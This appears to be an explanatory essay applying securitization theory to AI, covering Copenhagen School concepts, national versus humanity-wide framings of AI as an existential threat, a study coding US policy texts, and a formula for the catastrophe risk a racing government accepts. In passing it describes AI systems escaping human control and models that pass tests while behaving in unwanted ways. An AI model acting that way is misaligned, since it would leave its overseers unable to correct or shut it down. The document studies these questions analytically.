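# Securitization of AI and the risk of catastrophe that governments accept

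## What does it mean to securitize an issue?

Securitization is the process by which a community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The idea comes from international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, traces it to a research institute in Copenhagen at the end of the Cold War, when scholars were arguing over whether "security" covered only military threats or also poverty, migration and pollution. Ole Wæver, who worked there, thought these scholars had neglected to ask how any issue becomes a security issue. He sketched an answer in a 1989 working paper and developed it into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call the three and their followers the Copenhagen School.

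A government that comes to see artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national survival may waive, rush or hide the checks that would otherwise slow it down, and so run a greater risk of catastrophe. The same fear could also make it more careful. Telling which has happened requires a clear definition of securitization and a way to recognise it.

### From a claim to an emergency

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale. Governments leave the issues at one end alone. Political issues, in the middle, go through debate, budgets and legislation. Officials handle securitized issues, at the far end, quickly and under looser rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, lays out the scale with page references.

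An issue becomes securitized in steps. First, a person or body, called the securitizing actor, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is whatever the actor presents as needing protection. The actor is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, but can also be a lobbyist or pressure group. The referent object is most often the state, but it can be a national identity, an industry or an animal species. The actor then claims that the country must deal with this threat now, or there will be no country left to deal with any other problem. The actor uses this claim to ask for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, waivers and emergency powers, that bypass ordinary rules.

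So far there is only a securitizing move. The issue is securitized once the audience, meaning the people whose acceptance the move needs, accepts both the threat and the measures. The audience may be voters, a parliament or a small circle of officials. If they don't accept, the issue stays in ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde thought a move more likely to succeed when the speaker has authority and follows the familiar form of a security claim, and when the danger resembles things people already fear.

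Wæver treated calling something a security issue as an action. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding, for example, are getting married by saying it. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that an official who says "security" similarly claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger. Those in power decide when that right applies, and Wæver said bluntly that they can easily use it for selfish ends.

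Researchers who use the theory deliberately set aside whether a danger exists and study what a claim of mortal danger does to politics. That effect does not depend reliably on the size of the danger. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet only terrorism has been used to justify suspending civil rights. Claims can also have a large effect when the danger is small or absent. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens with George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held ready stocks of weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. A finding that officials have securitized AI would therefore not be evidence that the danger from AI is large or small.

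### Estonia, 2007

*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) follows one case of securitization from the first speeches to the result. In the spring of 2007, the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in Tallinn to a military graveyard. Members of the ethnic Russian minority protested, police arrested 1,300 people, and one person died. Then floods of junk traffic from computers around the world knocked out the websites of the president, the parliament, government agencies, news media and the two largest banks.

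The securitizing actors were ministers and officials. The defence minister spoke of a national security situation, and the head of the country's cyber-defence committee called the attacks a kind of terrorism. To establish a referent object, officials tied the network to the nation, since a crashed website does not obviously endanger anyone's survival. Estonia had used its digital services to set itself apart from Russia and from its own Soviet past, and a government IT consultant described the network as part of the country's independence. The talk of war created the urgency. As for exceptional measures, Estonia wanted its allies to invoke Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

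Estonia's two audiences responded differently. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Times* adopted the language of cyberwar and urged NATO to do more. The NATO governments, whose consent Estonia needed, would not go that far. Estonian investigators could not trace the attacks to the Russian state, the attacks had not affected electricity or transport, and, as one British newspaper remarked, nobody had died. The allies sent technical teams, and over the next year NATO adopted a cyber-defence policy, created an authority to manage it and supported an expert centre in Tallinn.

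Hansen and Nissenbaum judge this "at least a partially successful" securitization. That is generous by the strict standard of 1998, because no exceptional measure followed. An alliance can create a policy, an authority and an expert centre without breaking any of its rules.

### Audiences, contexts and routines

Results like the split between newspapers and allies led later scholars to rework the concept of the audience, which the 1998 book covers only briefly. Thierry Balzacq argued that a securitizing actor has to speak to what listeners already feel and need, which makes the process closer to a negotiation than an announcement. Mark Salter divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe found a case in which audiences disagreed: in 2003 the British public withheld its support for the invasion of Iraq, but Parliament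 voted for it and Tony Blair went to war. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka draw on such work for the notion of an enabling audience, the one whose consent empowers the actor. That audience would be the legislature for a spending bill, but it might be a dozen people for a classified programme.

Critics also faulted the Copenhagen School for sometimes writing as if the word "security" had force regardless of who said it or where. They replied that much of the outcome depends on circumstances. For example, it helped Estonian officials who spoke of terrorism in 2007 that they did so during the War on Terror. The political system is also part of the context. Most early studies dealt with democracies, where there is a visible public to persuade, and some critics doubted that the theory applied elsewhere. Juha Vuori, who studied China, argued that it can, provided that researchers adjust their ideas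 of who the audience is and what counts as extraordinary. In his view, leaders there, as elsewhere, make security claims to protect their legitimacy.

The Paris School, a loose group that includes Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, revised the theory more radically by dropping the requirement of a speech. It studies the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and argues that an issue can become a security matter through databases, forms and professional habits, without a minister declaring anything. Balzacq showed how the European Union's information-sharing systems turned some of their users into security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied airport waiting zones, which look like suspensions of normal law but which governments often create through ordinary legislation. If she is right, researchers who look only for declared emergencies will miss a good deal of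 securitization.

Hansen and Nissenbaum give a related warning about technification, which means presenting an issue as one for technical experts alone. This can reduce alarm while still keeping the public out of the debate.

### Threats, risks and the way back

Other scholars doubted that all security language calls for emergency measures. Writing about climate change in 2012, Olaf Corry proposed the term "riskification" for framing an issue as a risk rather than a threat. Threat-based framing names an adversary, such as an invader, and calls for urgent, exceptional action to defeat it. Risk-based framing points to conditions that could cause harm, such as land lying below sea level, and calls for precaution and continuing management, such as building dykes and inspecting them regularly.

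Wæver noted part of the difficulty in 1995: nobody intends environmental damage, whereas the language of security developed around conflicts between opponents who mean each other harm. Framing an issue as a threat justifies different actions from framing it as a risk. The AI race narrative, the claim that states are competing for a decisive lead and that the loser will suffer lasting harm, frames AI as a threat. A demand that developers test systems before releasing them frames AI as a risk, even if the official who makes it also uses the word "security".

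Wæver preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. His slogan was "less security, more politics". He pointed out that a state speaks of security only when it has a problem and a response to it, so it is better off when it has no need to speak of security. This contradicts the common assumption that more security is better.

Wæver's main example was détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe treated contact with the West as a danger to their survival and used that danger to justify repressing their citizens. The West German leader Willy Brandt reasoned that if the West stopped threatening those regimes, they would lose some of their excuses for repression. Wæver did not claim that this brought the regimes down in 1989, only that it softened them. By then, he argued,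 the ruling elites had lost faith in their own calls to order, and nobody issued another.

Many scholars think this preference is too sweeping. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS, which Baele and Thomson summarise, found that a security label brought attention and money but also moved the response away from civil society and towards soldiers and intelligence agencies. Some climate change researchers want more alarm because they think ordinary politics has been too slow. Rita Floyd has set out criteria for when a securitization is morally right.

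### What the theory can prove

The theory is hard to use as evidence, partly because its test for successful securitization is vague. In the 1998 book, a claim of existential threat must gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, but nobody has said how much is enough. Some researchers treat a change of policy as the sign of success, but policies can change a little or a lot, so the threshold is still unclear.

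Cyber security shows how hard it is to judge whether an issue has been securitized. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde dismissed the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempt at securitization that had no wider effects. In 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum concluded that cyber security had been successfully securitized, citing among other evidence a presidential commission that Bill Clinton had set up in 1996, two years before the first judgement was published.

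Audiences are also hard to identify. Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, usually humanity, and conceded that the audience in such cases may be impossible to identify. This makes it easy to miss when an audience refuses a securitizing move. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka complain that the literature studies mostly successes, which shows little about how often alarming speeches fail.

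The hardest thing to show is that calling something a security issue caused the measures that followed. A contributor to the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva argued that securitization theory describes a process but falls well short of a causal explanation, partly because it neglects how opponents argue back. Stritzel (2007) found a problem in the theory's foundations. Uttering "security" cannot be enough to create a security issue if the audience decides whether it becomes one, because the utterance is then only a request.

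Baele and Thomson treat the Covid-19 pandemic as close to a textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron declared France at war with the virus, and severe restrictions accompanied the speech. Sweden's leaders avoided such language and relied on milder norms. This contrast doesn't show that the words made the difference, because each government may have chosen its language to suit the policy it already wanted. Estonia raises the same doubt, since NATO might well have built its centre after any attack of that size, whatever the ministers in Tallinn had called it.

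The methods in most studies are not rigorous enough to settle these doubts. Baele and Thomson note that researchers rarely explain which speeches they chose or why, and that only a handful have used quantitative methods.

A president's speech about AI is good evidence of a securitizing move, but it does not show that the move succeeded. Evidence of success would have to include a waived rule, a skipped review or a new power, along with some sign of who agreed to it. There would also have to be reason to think the measure would not have happened anyway, for instance for commercial reasons.

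### Four terms from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing its goals line by line, so a model can perform well in tests and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

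Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that is acting against their interests. It could happen without a foreign enemy, through a failure of alignment in a country's own system.

Superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about when anyone could build one and whether its builders could keep control of it.

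## Whose survival is at stake when AI is called an existential threat?

People who call AI an existential threat can mean two things. Some make a national claim, that a rival country could build the most powerful AI first and use it to dominate or destroy their own. Others make a humanity-wide claim, that AI could kill people everywhere or permanently take control away from them, whichever country builds it. A government has a reason to speed up AI development if it accepts the national claim, and to slow it down if it accepts the humanity-wide claim.

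### The national claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a widely read version of the national claim in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to align superintelligent systems (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). He later founded an AI-focused investment firm, so he has a financial interest in the future he predicts.

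In his essay, Aschenbrenner predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, will arrive by about 2027. AGI systems would then do AI research themselves, and superintelligence would soon follow. The first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over rivals with nuclear weapons. He most fears that China will steal the key models just before this happens, and he concludes that "the United States must win".

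In securitization theory, the main referent object of Aschenbrenner's essay is the United States and the threat is China. He also wants to protect "the free world", which is larger than one state, so his essay formally counts as an attempt at macrosecuritization. But he still names an adversary and calls for the same measures as someone making a purely national claim would. Dubach lists several of these measures in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner wants AI labs to be as secure as the B-21 bomber programme, and he wants nuclear deterrence to cover American data centres. He also expects the government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028.

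Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger of losing control of AI. He thinks researchers can solve alignment if they have enough time, and that winning the race would give them that time. A country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous point, which a lead of one or two months would not allow. His argument assumes the leader would be willing to give up part of its lead. A government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead may refuse, and it may keep racing even when it has no competitor. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after Germany's effort to build an atomic bomb had failed.

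### The humanity-wide claim

The best-known statement of the claim that AI threatens humanity as a whole is a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, in May 2023. It declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It names no country and proposes no measures.

Chinese and Western scientists meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issued statements in Oxford in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. The Beijing statement warned that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It set out red lines that no developer should cross, and argued that joint research and careful international governance could deal with most of the danger.

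Some diplomats and lawyers make the same claim. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It cites UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged world leaders to adopt a system of governance for the "existential threat" from AI that companies develop without guardrails.

### Where the claims conflict

The table sets out what each claim implies.

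| | National claim | Humanity-wide claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs protection | The nation and its allies | Everyone |
| Where the danger comes from | A rival that gets ahead | AI that people cannot control |
| What would be a disaster | The rival builds it first | Anyone builds it unsafely |
| Measures it supports | Faster development, secrecy, bans on selling advanced chips to the rival, deterrence | Safety testing, shared limits, inspections, an international pause |

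Inspections show most clearly how treating AI as a threat to humanity conflicts with treating it as a threat to the nation. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of their AI systems, each would need to check that the other was complying. On the first view, Americans would be safer if Chinese inspectors could enter an American data centre, but on the second, the same visit would hand secrets to the enemy.

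*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes other ways in which the claim that AI threatens a nation's survival can work against the claim that it threatens humanity's. States that treat AI as a matter of national survival are likely to use it for military purposes, spend more on the race and take less care, which makes international agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, a state that expected to lose the race might bomb its rival's data centres before the rival could win.

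Some national measures, such as stopping spies from stealing an advanced model, also protect other countries. A government can also fear the technology for purely national reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists loss of control beside strategic competition and terrorism in its chapter on AI and national security. A country whose own AI escaped control would suffer along with everyone else, so a government that takes this danger seriously has a national reason to be careful. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a speaker wants to protect than on what the speaker presents as the danger and which measures follow.

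Many speakers mix the two claims. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes the last book that Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, co-wrote. It warns that a contest for a dominant intelligence could end with humanity losing control or with one unchecked victor ruling everyone. Readers could take this as a reason to stop the contest or to win it. Lindsay suspects that this ambiguity is useful to AI firms and defence contractors, which can sell products and policies with either story. The danger may still be real, but the ambiguity is a good reason to look at what speakers ask for as well as what they fear.

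### How American texts frame AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for these patterns in 25 texts, which they treat as speech acts. The texts came from American government bodies, from technical and scientific organisations and experts, and from the press, mainly CNN and the *New York Times*. They found the government documents by searching official websites for texts that explicitly linked AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They included some texts that did not fit their hypothesis.

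They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization". They drew the initial codes from securitization theory and added more after a first reading. A text-analysis program counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383.

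The pairs of codes are more informative than the totals:

| | Appears with "adversary" | Appears with "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 18 times | 0 times |
| "Regulation" | 1 time | 19 times |

Passages about military AI also discussed enemies, and passages about regulation also discussed catastrophe. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if claims about a nation's survival and claims about humanity's survival were mostly made separately.

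The study found two "grammars", or typical patterns of argument, in the government texts, one based on threat and the other on risk. The contrast is clearest between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Each figure is a code's share of all the codings in that document.

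| Code | 2023 executive order | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The executive order mostly describes dangers that agencies should manage, and "risk" alone accounts for 42.24% of its codings. The commission's text, which the study cites as an interim report of November 2019, refers to China 696 times. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, is even more military, with 43.7% of its codings under "militarization". Two texts used neither grammar, including a 2024 State Department statement that the study classed as ordinary politics.

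Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the differences come mainly from each body's job. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries, while civilian departments manage dangers through rules and procedures. The president's politics may also matter, since most threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this inconclusive. Trump's 2020 order on the use of AI in federal agencies, for instance, was closer to the risk-based pattern.

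Most of the technical texts warned of a danger to humanity as a whole. The main exceptions were Aschenbrenner's essay and *Project 2025*, a conservative policy programme that calls for an end to helping the Chinese Communist Party with AI. The study classes the IDAIS statements as risk-based because they call for governance rather than emergency powers. It classes the CAIS sentence as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war.

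That last judgement is open to interpretation. The CAIS sentence uses the word "risk" and names no adversary, so another reader could reasonably have put it in the risk-based group. The article reports no test of whether a second person, working separately, would have assigned the same codes. The percentages rest on many judgements of this kind, so they are less precise than they look.

The choice of texts also limits what the study can show. The authors picked only 25 texts and did not sample them at random. An executive order tells agencies what to do, so it was likely to contain more about regulation than a report from a commission on national security. The IDAIS statements came from international meetings, so they fit awkwardly in a study of American discourse. Most of the texts also predate 2025, so the study shows little about the second Trump administration.

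A larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, analysed 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025. It found three patterns, which present AI as an opportunity, as a risk and as something to control. The risk pattern covers biased algorithms, lost jobs and disinformation rather than war or extinction. How prominent existential claims appear therefore depends heavily on which documents a researcher collects.

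Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research, and they favour risk-based policy. Their preference is separate from the counts and doesn't undermine them. They found that American institutions described AI in different ways, but did not test whether audiences accepted those descriptions or whether the descriptions changed policy.

### Why fear of a rival tends to prevail

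Securitization theorists had reason to expect that claims about a nation's survival would have the advantage over claims about humanity's. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, start from the observation that most securitization happens between states or similar groups, which can easily present one another as threats. Speakers who want to protect all of humanity have trouble finding an audience, and they lack the obvious outsider against whom a state's people can unite.

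Claims that something larger than a single state is under threat sometimes succeed. During the Cold War, governments on both sides treated many local conflicts as part of one struggle between communism and the West. But each side was defending itself against the other. When AI is described as a danger to everyone, there is no such enemy, unless people come to see the AI itself as one.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in March 2023, studied why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers that humans create. His doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onwards. It looks more briefly at others, including nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, global warming and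 biodiversity loss.

Sears first looked for a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, made by someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue. He counted the case as a failure if the move did not lead states to do enough to reduce or remove the danger. To explain the outcome, he asked whether the great powers came to see the issue mainly as a threat to humanity or as a contest between nations.

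Three conditions influence which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much power domestic groups such as the military or scientists have over the government and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. The abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* concludes that macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear a rival more than the danger to everyone.

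Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union built rival arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention is more encouraging, because the great powers did agree to a ban.

One objection is that Sears's conclusion is hard to test because his way of coding cases leaves researchers to decide for themselves how much action would have been enough. His definition of failure also combines whether states accepted that humanity was in danger with whether the danger shrank, and one can happen without the other. States sometimes reduce a danger to everyone for national reasons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States ended its biological weapons programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that the treaty came later. If so, one of the best examples of humanity protecting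 itself began for reasons of national security.

Sears had only three detailed cases, and the AI case had not ended when he died, two months before the CAIS statement. Rivalry might also explain both why leaders talk about national security and why they fail to cooperate, in which case changing how they talk would achieve little.

In *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's proposal of a security policy for the whole species, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that humanity is a safe choice of referent object. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, they argue, and that is likely to be the most powerful states, which may present their own interests as everyone's. Habits from national security, such as emergency powers and the search for enemies, could then spread to the whole planet. A worldwide ban on training more powerful AI, for example, would suit whichever country was ahead when it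 took effect, and other governments might reasonably suspect that this was its purpose.

Other scholars think rivalry does not explain all the problems with the claim that humanity's survival is at stake. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) argues that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption of an open-ended future. Warnings that humanity may run out of time conflict with that assumption, so governments come to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as permanent conditions that people can live with. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) attributes nuclear states' refusal to disarm partly to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity.

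*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) argues that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the weapons, and giving them up had become hard. A summary of the paper, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, suggests that AI might follow the same path. The risk in any one year could seem low enough to accept, even if the risk over many years was high.

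### Claims that experience cannot contradict

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, offers a psychological reason why some claims about AI are easier to securitize than others. He separates "low-AGI", commercial systems that the public can use, from "high-AGI", state systems for defence, intelligence and national survival. He then applies construal-level theory from social psychology, which holds that people picture familiar things in concrete detail but think about distant things in abstract terms. Abstract thinking leaves more room for ideology.

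If an official tells engineers that a commercial model threatens civilisation, they can compare the claim with their daily experience of what the model can do and how it fails. Hardly anyone outside a rival's military has used its secret AI, so an official who says that this AI threatens the nation meets much less resistance. Max calls this difference in how likely such claims are to succeed differential securitization.

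Max expects three conditions to decide whether officials can move commercial AI into the security category: whether its abilities come close to giving a state a decisive military advantage, how much control security agencies have over access and information, and whether people already see the other country as a rival. He cites American limits on chip exports to China as a success, and suggests that European companies with good experience of Chinese markets are harder to persuade.

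The second condition could make securitization reinforce itself. A government that declares AI a security matter can classify the research, which leaves fewer outsiders with the knowledge to dispute what officials say about it. With fewer people able to check the work, risks would also be more likely to go unexamined.

Max presents no data and asks other researchers to test whether these effects occur. Some of the available evidence fits his argument poorly. In the study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, technical experts made most of the claims about danger to humanity, although they know AI better than most officials do. Max could answer that these experts were warning about future systems that nobody has used.

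If he is right, lack of experience should help the national and humanity-wide claims equally, so it cannot explain why governments would favour one over the other. A more likely explanation is that the national claim involves war between countries, which everybody knows happens, whereas nobody has seen an AI system take control of a country. The national claim therefore has the advantage that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde saw in familiar dangers.

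## Why would an emergency raise the risk of catastrophe a government accepts?

Officials who come to believe that a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival can run a greater risk with their own AI programme in two ways. They may weigh the risk and decide that avoiding defeat justifies it. Or they may never weigh it, because the emergency has pushed aside the people and tests that would have shown them how large it was.

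Accepted risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker still goes ahead. Unexamined risk is added risk that nobody has weighed, because officials waived, hid or rushed the review. An emergency can raise one without changing the other. A cabinet that reads an honest estimate of 10% and proceeds anyway has a high accepted risk and no unexamined risk. A cabinet that would never knowingly proceed above 1%, but has cancelled the tests that would have revealed a 10% risk, has a low accepted risk and a high unexamined risk.

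### How to calculate the accepted risk

Suppose a government must choose between developing AI fast and developing it slowly. Going fast means fewer tests but a better chance of beating a rival. The government then wins the race, loses it to the rival, or suffers an AI catastrophe that ruins them both. Victory scores 1, catastrophe scores 0, and defeat scores L, which is usually somewhere in between. At L = 0.9 defeat is almost as good as victory, and at L = 0 it is as bad as catastrophe.

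Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the government goes fast, and w_f its chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Let p_s and w_s be the same two quantities if it goes slowly. The average score to expect from each choice is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average score in a world without one:

Going fast: (1 − p) × [w_f + (1 − w_f)L]

Going slowly: (1 − p_s) × [w_s + (1 − w_s)L]

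The government prefers to go fast as long as the upper line is larger. Setting the two lines equal and solving for p gives the accepted risk, p*:

p* = 1 − (1 − p_s) × [w_s + (1 − w_s)L] / [w_f + (1 − w_f)L]

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers and not estimates, going fast gives the government an 80% chance of winning, while going slowly gives it a 50% chance and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If L is 0.9, the slow choice scores 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.9405. The fast choice would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if it carried no risk of catastrophe, and it scores higher than the slow choice until its risk reaches 4.0%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

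| Score for defeat (L) | Meaning | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Defeat is almost as good as victory | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | Defeat is halfway between victory and catastrophe | 17.5% |
| 0 | Defeat is as bad as catastrophe | 38.1% |

The government holds the same beliefs about the technology and its rival in all three rows. Only its view of how bad defeat would be changes, and that alone raises the risk it accepts by more than ninefold. Most of its willingness to accept the risk comes from treating defeat as being as bad as extinction.

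Many experts put the danger from AI within the range of these figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when states race, based partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. In the example above, a government facing a 15% risk would go ahead only if it scored defeat below about 0.57.

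Fear of defeat raises the accepted risk only if moving faster would make defeat less likely. When the chance of winning is the same at either speed, the two square brackets in the formula are identical and cancel out. The accepted risk then equals p_s, which is 1% here, whatever the score for defeat. An official who wants to justify haste therefore has to persuade the audience that losing would be terrible and that going faster would make winning more likely.

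The accepted risk also rises if the government expects a catastrophe to happen anyway, for instance because the rival is careless. If the risk that remains when the government holds back is 10% instead of 1%, the accepted risk at L = 0.9 rises from 4.0% to 12.8%. The government is no more willing to add danger than before, since it would add up to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.0 in the first case. The accepted risk is higher because the starting risk is higher, which the government attributes to others.

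The rival can reason in the same way. Suppose the two start level and the first government speeds up as far as its accepted risk allows. The rival now has a 20% chance of winning if it stays slow and an even chance if it catches up. If it scores defeat as the first government does, it will tolerate a total risk of up to 7.1% at L = 0.9, 34% at L = 0.5 and about 75% at L = 0. Once it catches up, both sides have the same even chance of winning as at the start but face a higher risk of catastrophe, although each step made sense to the government that took it. Formal race games, which let both sides choose how much risk to run, contain the same trap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the best-known one, in which a term called enmity plays the role of L. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race although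 racing has a negative expected value.

### Whose defeat is it?

Someone who makes a securitizing move on behalf of a nation claims that losing the AI race would end the country. This puts L, the score for defeat, next to catastrophe at the bottom of the scale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on American AI policy, argues that security framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". On a binary scale, defeat cannot have an intermediate score such as 0.9 or 0.5.

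The right value of L depends on the referent object. If officials are protecting their citizens' lives, defeat by a foreign power is terrible but leaves most people alive, so L is well above 0. If they are protecting a constitution or a way of life, conquest may destroy it as thoroughly as extinction would, so L is close to 0. A ruler who cares only about the regime's survival also scores defeat near 0, because other people's deaths add nothing to the loss. Someone who speaks for humanity will usually put L near 1, because humanity survives whichever country wins.

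The score depends on more than the referent object. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent. Someone who shared this fear could speak for all of humanity and still score a rival's victory very low. A leader who took the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" literally would score defeat below catastrophe. At L = −0.5, the government in the example would accept a risk of 64.6%.

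*Superintelligence Strategy* cites this slogan and warns that similar reasoning could push officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI. Under the formula, officials could accept that risk without being reckless or stupid if they gave defeat a low score and believed that speed would prevent it. The warning is a prediction, and the paper offers no evidence that any officials reason this way.

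*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes hypothetical military leaders who believe they have a 99% chance of losing a war unless they give AI weapons more autonomy, which would bring a 10% chance of losing control of them. The paper suggests that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk. Whether they should depends on how bad they think defeat is compared with losing control of the weapons. If the weapons guaranteed victory as long as they stayed under control, and holding back carried no risk of catastrophe, the gamble would be a bad one for anyone who scored defeat at 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 (losing control) to 1 (victory).

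Giving defeat and extinction the same score also requires a strange view of extinction. Roussel and colleagues avoid this by scoring catastrophe below even the most complete defeat. Suppose a government scores victory at 1, total subordination to its rival at 0 and catastrophe at −1. On the earlier scale, where catastrophe is 0 and victory is 1, defeat then scores 0.5. The accepted risk is 17.5%, less than half what it would be if the two disasters scored the same. Officials can therefore believe that defeat would destroy everything the nation values and still accept much less risk than the 38.1% in the table, provided they think extinction would be worse.

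### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula assumes that going faster makes victory more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the argument for racing also depends on superintelligence suddenly giving its first owner a decisive military advantage. If military power grew gradually with better AI, other states could run their own programmes and keep up. If they could see a decisive advantage coming, they could interfere before it arrived.

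Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that spies might make any lead short-lived. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If it is not, an American sprint might persuade it to start, which would cancel the gain from sprinting.

A government accepts much less risk when going fast improves its chance of winning by less. If going fast raised that chance from 50% to 55% instead of to 80%, the accepted risk at L = 0.9 would fall from 4.0% to 1.5%. But at L = 0, where the government equates defeat with extinction, it would still accept a 10.0% risk of catastrophe.

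The formula also treats the score for defeat and the risk of catastrophe as separate, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the two move together. A technology powerful enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap in ability, which is when control would be hardest. Anyone who argues that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the world should therefore estimate that p, the danger of building it quickly, is high.

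Katzke and Futerman identify two further dangers that make racing less attractive than the example suggests. A losing rival might attack data centres and start a war, a risk that p has to include. A government in control of superintelligence would also have unprecedented power over its own people. If winning destroyed the democracy that officials set out to protect, victory would no longer deserve a score of 1. The risk of war is more speculative, because the obvious targets belong to nuclear-armed states, which might deter an attack.

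Going slowly may carry a higher risk than the 1% in the example. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the danger from AI into two parts. One comes from the systems already in use and accumulates month by month. The other comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each advance, but it also exposes people to the existing systems for longer. If the monthly danger is large and safety research achieves little, going slowly can make a catastrophe more likely.

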